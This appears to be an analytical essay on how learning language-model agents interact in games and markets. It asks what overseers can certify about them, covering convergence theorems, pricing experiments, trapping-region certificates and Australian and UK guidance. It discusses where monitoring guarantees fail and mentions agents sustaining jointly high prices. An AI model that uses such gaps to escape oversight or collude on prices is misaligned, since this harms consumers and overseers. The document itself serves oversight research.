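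The theorem is compatible with much behaviour that looks like a failure to settle. Two players who take turns getting their preferred outcome can be at an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so can two sellers who both charge 0.36, if each expects undercutting to start a price war. A forecast of "close to some equilibrium" may therefore not determine whether prices will be high, low or cycling.

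The theorem also excludes many of the games where cycling is best established. It requires that at least one player could announce a single action, let the others choose their best replies, and still get at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In matching pennies, a player who announces an action loses a point, but it can guarantee an expected payoff of zero by mixing evenly. In Shapley's game, a player who announces an action gets 0 but could guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3. Neither player meets the condition in either game, so the theorem covers neither game. The Kohlberg–Mertens game does meet the condition, but this does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Kang lets each path approach its own equilibrium of the repeated game.

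The assumption about initial beliefs is demanding too. For agents that sample hypotheses, the proof requires each agent's finite list of hypotheses to include the opponent's true plan. The lists in the experiments contain simple deterministic rules, but an opponent that samples hypotheses follows a more complicated, random plan, which strictly speaking does not seem to be on the list. An operator who rewrites the prompt halfway through would also break the assumption that plans are fixed at the start. The theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes.

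Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself in five games, with 20 runs of at least 200 rounds for each game and method. In the final rounds, agents that used the sampling method chose actions consistent with some equilibrium 100% of the time in all five games. So did agents that simply predicted the opponent's next move and replied to it. The unaided model did so 100% of the time in four games but never in the fifth.

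This measure is generous because it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that alternated between them, as the smaller Qwen model often did, would also score 100%. In a stricter test, agents were told to expect a particular cooperative strategy and scored on whether they followed it. The sampling method scored at least 99.5% in every game, and the other two scored zero. When agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards, the sampling method's scores fell to 73–79%, still far above the others.

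In the sampling method, the language model picks a description of the opponent from a list, and a separate program simulates the possible replies and chooses the best. The experiments therefore support the claim that a language model with a suitable planner can sustain cooperation it has been told to expect. They don't show that ordinary agents will meet the theorem's conditions on their own. The experiments also cover only games with an equilibrium in pure actions.

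Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep the Bayesian approach but reach a different result. Their agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do. Two copies of one model in a Prisoner's Dilemma may then both cooperate, because each expects the other to make the same choice. If the agents' initial beliefs give some probability to the truth, the agents converge to *subjective embedded equilibria*. These need not be Nash equilibria, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the preference graph has arrows leading out of mutual cooperation.

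Meulemans and colleagues also construct beliefs broad enough to satisfy that condition, but for idealised agents that consider every computable world. The result is relevant to most of these experiments, which pair a model with a copy of itself. Copies might cooperate because they learn about their opponent, reason about their similarity or share a habit, and this cooperation need not carry over to two different models.

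### Selection by operators

The preference graph is easier to apply when operators choose between deployments. Each action is then a whole deployment, as in α-Rank. The pricing experiments supply some of the payoffs.

The Gemini deployment that updated its prices every 25 periods earned 71% to 72% of the total profit against four standard learners, in ten runs each. Bichler and colleagues take this as a reason for sellers to adopt it. But an arrow depends on whether a seller would earn more with the new system than with the old one, and a seller could get a larger share of the profit yet earn less if the total shrank.

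A rough calculation from the rest of their figures suggests that a seller whose rival already uses the language model would do better with a standard learner. When this deployment faced a standard learner, the two sellers together kept 16% to 28% of the gains from trade, so the learner got roughly 4% to 8%. When it faced a copy of itself, the sellers together kept 5%, or 2.5% each. An arrow therefore leads away from the profile where both use the language model, even though the language model wins every direct comparison.

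Something similar may apply to the price-naming agents. Two of them together kept about 85% of the gains, or about 42% each. In the one run where the rival gave probabilities and could see prices, it earned about 65%. If that run is typical, one of two price-naming sellers would gain by switching to the rival's method.

These arrows are useful only while the payoffs stay roughly the same. Each new model adds an action to the game, and the old attractors may then stop attracting play. Operators also make few decisions, often judge results over short periods, and may choose a model for its cost or reputation instead of the profit it earns in this market. The profit advantage over slow learners largely disappeared against learners that could work out what every price would have earned.

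### Attractor claims without a Morse graph

Nobody seems to have published a chain recurrent set or a Morse graph for interacting language models. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none, although several of the preprints use similar terms or methods.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics with copies of themselves and with one another. They represented the conversations as points in a numerical space and tracked how those points moved. Each model's conversations with itself tended towards a characteristic region of this space and a characteristic style, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners more than others did. For example, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy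 to influence.

Conversations on different topics ended up in similar places, which is some evidence of attraction. But it doesn't establish a trapping region, and a style of conversation may persist only because each model always writes that way. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) interprets similar measurements more cautiously. It treats the time a loop spends in one area, and how often it returns, as practical indicators, not as proof of an attractor in the classical sense.

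*V-MORALS* (2026) builds Morse graphs from images, using a learned latent space. The same approach could be tried on conversations, but two transcripts with almost the same numerical representation may contain different promises, prices or instructions, and so continue differently. The graph would then use one cell, with one set of arrows, for situations to which the models respond differently.

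## What an overseer could and could not certify

A full Morse graph of several interacting models may be out of reach, but an overseer may not need one. Often the overseer only wants to know that play will stay away from some part of the strategy space. Call a guarantee of the following form a *certificate*:

*From these starting points, under this class of learning rules and errors, play stays in this region.*

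A certificate has to include the starting points, the learning rules and the size of the errors, because nobody could check such a claim without them.

### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Given a trapping region, an overseer could certify that play starting anywhere inside it will stay inside, even if the play is chaotic. This guarantee holds despite any error smaller than the region's margin.

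The check also requires applying the rule only once to the whole region. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* points out that this is enough to show whether the region maps into its interior, without following play into the distant future.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This does not show where play goes from any other profile, and learners almost never start exactly at an equilibrium. Nearby play may circle the equilibrium, as in matching pennies, or move away from it, as happens near the even mix in the coordination game where players lose a point for choosing the same action.

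A strict equilibrium attracts nearby play, as every attractor does. But an overseer who knows only that an attractor exists doesn't know how close play has to start to be drawn to it. Finding out takes a calculation, which is easy for some payoffs.

### A worked certificate for the replicator dynamic

The payoff sums behind the test for resilience to aggregate deviations can supply the numbers. As before, H is a set of pure profiles and W is the total probability of all profiles outside it. Φ(β, α) is the sum of what each player would gain at β by switching alone to its action in α. Under the replicator dynamic, Abbadi and colleagues show that

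dW/dt = Σ x_α x_β Φ(β, α),

where α runs over the profiles outside H and β runs over all profiles.

Suppose that every aggregate deviation from H to an outside profile loses at least c, and that none between two outside profiles gains more than M. The profiles in H have a total probability of 1 − W, so

dW/dt ≤ −cW(1 − W) + MW² = −W(c − (c + M)W).

W therefore falls whenever it is positive but below c/(c + M), so any limit on W below that value defines a trapping region. This threshold follows easily from the identity that Abbadi and colleagues published.

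With c = 0.2 and M = 1, play is trapped while W is below 1/6. An overseer could certify, for example, that if the outside profiles start with a total probability of 0.15, that total will never rise above 0.15.

Errors in the payoffs shrink the region. If every value of Φ could be wrong by 0.1, the overseer has to assume that c is only 0.1 and M is 1.1, which lowers the limit on W to 1/12. If the values could be wrong by 0.2, c might be zero, and the overseer could not use the formula to certify anything. The payoffs must be known more accurately than Φ, because Φ adds up a difference between two payoffs for each player. With three players, keeping the error in Φ below 0.1 requires knowing every payoff to within about 0.017.

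The certificate can also allow for a steady leak, where exploration, operators who occasionally reset a model, or some other process keeps adding probability to the outside profiles. With exact payoffs, the inward pull W(0.2 − 1.2W) peaks at about 0.008 per unit of time, when W = 1/12, and play can stay trapped if the leak is smaller than that. With a leak of 0.005, for example, play that starts with W below 0.136 stays below it, and W eventually falls to about 0.031 or less. If the values of Φ could also be wrong by 0.1, the largest tolerable leak is about 0.002.

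The set H can be a single strict equilibrium. In the coordination game above, one such equilibrium has the first player using the first action and the second player using the second. Here c = 1 and M = 2, so play is trapped if this profile's initial probability is above 2/3.

### The same game under different learning rules

Matching pennies with passing shows how much a certificate depends on the learning rules it covers. Let H contain the four profiles in which nobody passes. If the players move from (heads, heads) towards (pass, tails), the matcher loses 3 and the opponent gains 2, for a total of −1. No deviation out of H has a larger total, so c = 1. The largest total gain between outside profiles is 4, so M = 4 and play is trapped while W is below 1/5. This covers two players who each pass up to 10% of the time, since W is then at most 0.19.

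The earlier check of this game, done separately for each player, gives a much larger trapping region, where each player passes at most 40% of the time and W can be as high as 0.64. The general formula gives a smaller region because it assumes the worst case for every pair of profiles.

Suppose the opponent learns twice as fast as the matcher. The opponent's gains then count double in the equation for W, and the total for the move from (heads, heads) towards (pass, tails) becomes −3 + 4 = 1, so the formula no longer certifies anything. The 40% region still works, because each player passes less and less often however fast the other one learns. It also works for multiplicative weights with any learning rate, because that rule always lowers the probability of an action that earns less than every other action. An overseer could therefore use this certificate without knowing how fast the models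 learn.

For other FTRL rules with steep penalties, Abbadi and colleagues replace W with a quantity that weights each outside profile according to the penalty. With the same c and M, this quantity falls whenever W is below c/(c + M). The trapping region then has a different shape, and W must stay below that limit throughout it.

The formula can also miss attractors. Abbadi and colleagues calculate that in Jordan's game, some deviations from the six-profile loop have a Φ of exactly zero. That makes c zero and leaves no region to certify, even though the loop is an attractor. Their proof for such cases shows that some trapping region exists but doesn't give its size.

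To use any of these certificates, the overseer must first know that play is inside the region. The overseer sees only actions, so it has to estimate the probability W from them. Suppose the players' mixes barely change over 100 rounds, and 10 rounds end in an outside profile. The estimate of W is then 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03, so a limit of 1/6 is just over two standard errors above the estimate. If the limit is 1/12, the estimate exceeds it, which suggests that play is already outside the certified region.

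The calculation also assumes that the players randomise independently. Copies of one model that share a random seed, or agents that agree on a plan in messages, can break this assumption. The certificate holds only with some probability when the learners see noisy payoffs.

### Regions estimated from data

These calculations need a payoff table and a known learning rule. An overseer with neither could try to estimate the dynamic from observations and then look for trapping regions in the estimate. Most of the work on this comes from robotics and population biology.

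In 2022, *Morse Graphs* applied the grid method to three simulated robots: a pendulum (two state dimensions), a car that cannot reverse (three), and a two-link arm called an acrobot (four). The researchers ran short simulations from the corners of every grid cell, which took 6.6 million steps for the pendulum and up to 2.1 billion for the acrobot. For a pendulum with a learned controller, the grid method identified 98.5% of the starting points that lead to the goal, while a competing neural-network method identified 30%.

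For one of the car's controllers, the method identified no starting points that lead to the goal, because the grid was too coarse and 74% of the state space was merged into one supposed attractor. This was a safer failure than that of the competing methods, which wrongly labelled some starting points as leading to the goal. The results are certain if the researchers have a valid upper limit on how much the dynamic can stretch distances, but in practice they usually have only an estimate.

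Other methods use less data but give only a statistical guarantee. *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees* (2022) replaces most of the simulations with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a range of likely values at unmeasured points. *Identifying Nonlinear Dynamics with High Confidence from Sparse Data* (2022) attaches confidence levels of 95% or 97.5% to findings such as the existence of a fixed point. Runs at the same confidence level can differ in how much they detect. One run at 97.5% established a fixed point but missed a cycle of period two that another run at 97.5% found. These percentages are only as reliable as the statistical model used to compute them.

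A neural network can also stand in for the unknown dynamic. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* proved in 2025 that a sufficiently accurate network can recover any chosen Morse decomposition of the true dynamic, along with its Conley indices. The theorem holds in any finite number of dimensions, but it doesn't specify how accurate the network must be. The researchers ran no experiments, and they see no way to find a sharp accuracy threshold from finite data when they assume only that the dynamic is continuous.

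They illustrate the difficulty with a rule on a line that has exactly two fixed points. Arbitrarily close approximations to the rule can have one fixed point or three, so no amount of accuracy guarantees the right count.

In practice, the researchers suggest drawing extra arrows to allow for the network's error. If the allowance is large enough to cover the true dynamic, everything the Morse graph shows is correct, though a very large allowance merges everything into one node. Nobody knows the smallest safe allowance. Correct findings remain correct as more data comes in, so the researchers suggest that findings that persist may be trustworthy. Persistence is only evidence, because a false finding can also persist if the new data keeps missing the same part of the space.

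### Certificates in a compressed space

*Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics*, from September 2026, gives an explicit condition for systems with many dimensions. An encoder compresses each state into a few numbers, and a learned rule predicts how those numbers change. Suppose N is a trapping region for the learned rule, with a margin of τ. Take any original state that the encoder places in N, and compare two results:

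- compress the state, then apply the learned rule;
- apply the true dynamic, then compress the result.

If these two results always differ by less than τ, the guarantee in two dimensions extends to the full system, because the set of all original states that the encoder maps into N is a trapping region for the true dynamic.

The researchers tried this on two age-structured population models, a model of Mediterranean red coral, and an equation for how alloys separate into phases, which they simulated with 64 variables. They then searched for the largest mismatch and compared it with the margin.

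| System | Original dimensions | Compressed dimensions | Training pairs | Mismatch divided by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 3 | 2 | 64,000 | about 500 to 2,500 |
| Extended population model | 10 | 2 | 160,000 | about 1,000 to 1,300 |
| Red coral | 13 | 1 | 10,000 | 7 to 31 |
| Alloy equation | 64 | 1 | 30,000 | 63 to 93 |
| Alloy equation | 64 | 2 | 30,000 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Alloy equation | 64 | 3 | 30,000 | about 0.2 |

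The condition requires a ratio below 1, and it failed for every candidate region except those of the alloy equation with two or three compressed dimensions. For each of those, the researchers found no violation among more than 100,000 sampled states, but this does not prove that none exists. They also used each cell's corners, plus some padding, to estimate where the learned rule sends the cell, so the trapping regions in the compressed space are not fully certified either.

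The graphs were often right anyway. For the coral model, they showed the two stable states that earlier studies had found. For the alloy equation, the researchers used the compressed dynamics to predict which of two stable patterns 10,000 new starting points would reach. With three compressed dimensions, they predicted 60% correctly, left 40% undecided and got 0.07% wrong, averaged over 15 trials. These forecasts are impressive, but they come with no guarantee that they are correct.

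Two of the errors would matter to an overseer. On a fine grid, the three-dimensional population model appeared to have a third attractor, which was absent from the researchers' direct computation and disappeared on a coarser grid. In the coral model, the encoder placed an unstable fixed point inside the region of one of the stable states. The training data contained few examples near the unstable point because the system soon moves away from such points. Records from a normal deployment are likely to have the same gap, with many examples of settled behaviour and few near the boundary between two basins, where an overseer most needs to know what happens.

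These examples also have fewer dimensions than they seem to. The ten-dimensional model is a two-dimensional one with eight extra variables that shrink to zero, and the long-run behaviour of the alloy equation is five-dimensional. The learning dynamics in a large game may not simplify like this, since in some zero-sum games the only attractor is the whole strategy space.

Language-model agents pose another difficulty besides their hidden memory and random outputs. The overseer of a live market usually can't put the agents into whatever state it chooses, while the researchers could start their simulations from any state.

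### What the certificate leaves out

A trapping region can contain several attractors, so an overseer who knows that play is trapped may still not know which attractor it will reach. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics* warns that two trapping regions may lead to the same attractor if they overlap. Some starting points may lie outside every certified region. In matching pennies with passing, one certificate covers players who both pass at most 40% of the time. Another covers players who both pass more than 75% of the time, since passing is then the best action for each. If both pass 60% of the time, neither certificate applies.

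Knowing what kind of attractor to expect doesn't solve this problem. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result that among games with many players and few actions each, almost all that have a pure equilibrium are weakly acyclic. Without ties, the minimal attractors of these weakly acyclic games under the replicator dynamic are therefore strict equilibria. An overseer might then be confident that play will settle at a single profile without knowing which one.

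A trapping region alone doesn't show how long play will take either, because it guarantees only that play will not leave. The formula for W does give a rate in one case. With c = 0.2 and M = 1, play that starts at W = 0.1 reaches W = 0.01 within 16 units of time. For multiplicative weights with a small learning rate η, a unit of time is about 1/η rounds, so that is roughly 160 rounds if η is 0.1 and 1,600 if it is 0.01. An overseer who doesn't know the learning rate can't convert the bound into rounds. The bound also doesn't cover how long play from elsewhere takes to enter the region, or how long it takes to settle once inside.

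Behaviour inside the region can still surprise an observer. Abbadi and colleagues give a three-player game in which every deviation from H loses at least 1, so H has a strong certificate. Replicator play eventually converges to one face within the span of H, but it can first make a long detour away from that face, as in the earlier version of matching pennies with a fee. The certificate for H allows this detour, and no certificate could confine play to a small neighbourhood of that face.

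A trapping region can be harmful, because its definition refers only to the dynamic. For example, two sellers could be trapped in a region where both charge high prices. The overseer therefore has to decide which profiles are unacceptable before looking for a trapping region in which they are rare. If all the unacceptable profiles lie outside H, their probability is at most W.

That limit may be too weak for serious harms. A W just below 1/6 allows an unacceptable outcome in nearly one round out of six. If W keeps shrinking, the total exposure is limited. With c = 0.2 and M = 1, play that starts at W = 0.1 spends the equivalent of at most 0.76 time units outside H over its whole future. But with a leak of 0.005, W may level off at about 3%, so unacceptable outcomes could continue in about one round out of 33. That rate might be tolerable if the outcome is a bad price, but not if it is an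 attack on a power grid.

A certificate can also become invalid when the system changes. If an operator replaces a model, the new one may follow a different learning rule. A change in payoffs matters once it exceeds the margin. A new action creates profiles that nobody has checked. For example, if two players have ten actions each, giving each player one more adds 21 profiles.

The payoffs may also have been wrong from the start. Abbadi and colleagues point out that designers often have to turn an intended ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards, and that different numbers for the same ranking can produce drastically different long-run behaviour. With language models such as the alternating Qwen agents, the payoffs in the prompt may hardly affect play at all. In either case, a certificate based on those payoffs would be mathematically correct but would not apply to the actual system.

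### Comparison with regret bounds and tests

Regret bounds need much less information. They hold regardless of who the other players are or how they learn, so they still apply after an operator replaces one of those players, whereas a trapping-region certificate may not.

Regret bounds are much less useful for ruling out combinations of actions. In matching pennies with passing, for example, they cannot rule out both players passing, because two players who always pass have no regret. A certificate that each player passes at most 40% of the time limits the probability that both pass to 16%, and in the replicator dynamic that probability then falls towards zero. But the certificate doesn't show what each player will earn, so an overseer who also cares about earnings would want a regret bound as well.

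Direct tests use the actual models, prompts, tools and memory, so they can reveal problems that a payoff table omits. But a test covers only the starting points and run lengths that the testers tried. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar runs would fail. That confidence does not extend to runs that are ten times as long or that start from a situation they never sampled.

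Testers could check a certificate by deliberately starting the agents near the edge of the proposed region and watching whether they move inwards. These runs can be short, because the certificate already covers what happens later if play moves inwards everywhere along the edge. Testers may need very many starting points, though, because the edge of an 18-dimensional region has 17 dimensions. A single run that moves outwards would refute the certificate for a deterministic system, but if the agents choose at random, testers would have to repeat each start many times.

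### What official guidance asks for

Some of the most direct official guidance on interacting models comes from Australia, where the government commissioned two reports from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The earlier one, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covers agents that work together in an environment one organisation controls. In its announcement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes the institute's chief scientist, Tiberio Caetano: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." The department lists risks that tests of a single agent don't capture, including cascading communication breakdowns, shared blind spots, groupthink and coordination failures.

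Game theory supports Caetano's point. Each learner in matching pennies follows a sensible rule, and the cycle exists only because there are two of them.

The 2025 report calls for several kinds of evidence that point to the same conclusion, because researchers understand the behaviour of language models too poorly to rely on any one method. It recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, from controlled simulations to monitored pilot programmes. It also recommends that organisations combine simulations with data from real use, compare the results with suitable baselines, and use *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.

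A trapping-region certificate could be one of these kinds of evidence, but the report's main concern, the validity of measurements, would apply to it too. A simulation might show that the payoffs trap play in a region, but the organisation would still need evidence that the agents respond to those payoffs. Data from the pilot stage could help supply that evidence.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that interact across organisational boundaries. Its framework, which the Australian government published in August 2026, maps selected risks to possible controls and to the people who can apply them. Who can act also matters for certificates. A company may know its own model's goals and learning rule but not those of its rivals, so perhaps no single company could calculate c and M. A regulator could collect the information from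 all of them, but the certificate would lapse whenever one of them made a large enough change.

*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), describes how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. The DRCF's members regulate competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The mathematics cannot determine which outcomes a region must exclude, but rules in these areas can help an overseer decide.

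Some controls work without predicting how agents will learn. The National AI Centre, in *When AI agents interact*, advises Australian organisations to limit what an agent can access and to use agreed standards for connecting it to others. If the permission system works, an agent cannot take an action it has no permission for, whatever its learning rule or payoffs. This is a stronger guarantee than a trapping region can give.

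Permissions apply to each agent separately, so they can exclude only individual actions. Two sellers may each have good reasons to charge a high price at times, and the harm may come only when both do so together. Barring both from charging it would prevent the harm but also the legitimate uses. If both keep the option, an overseer would need evidence about how the two agents respond to each other to show that they will rarely charge the high price together.
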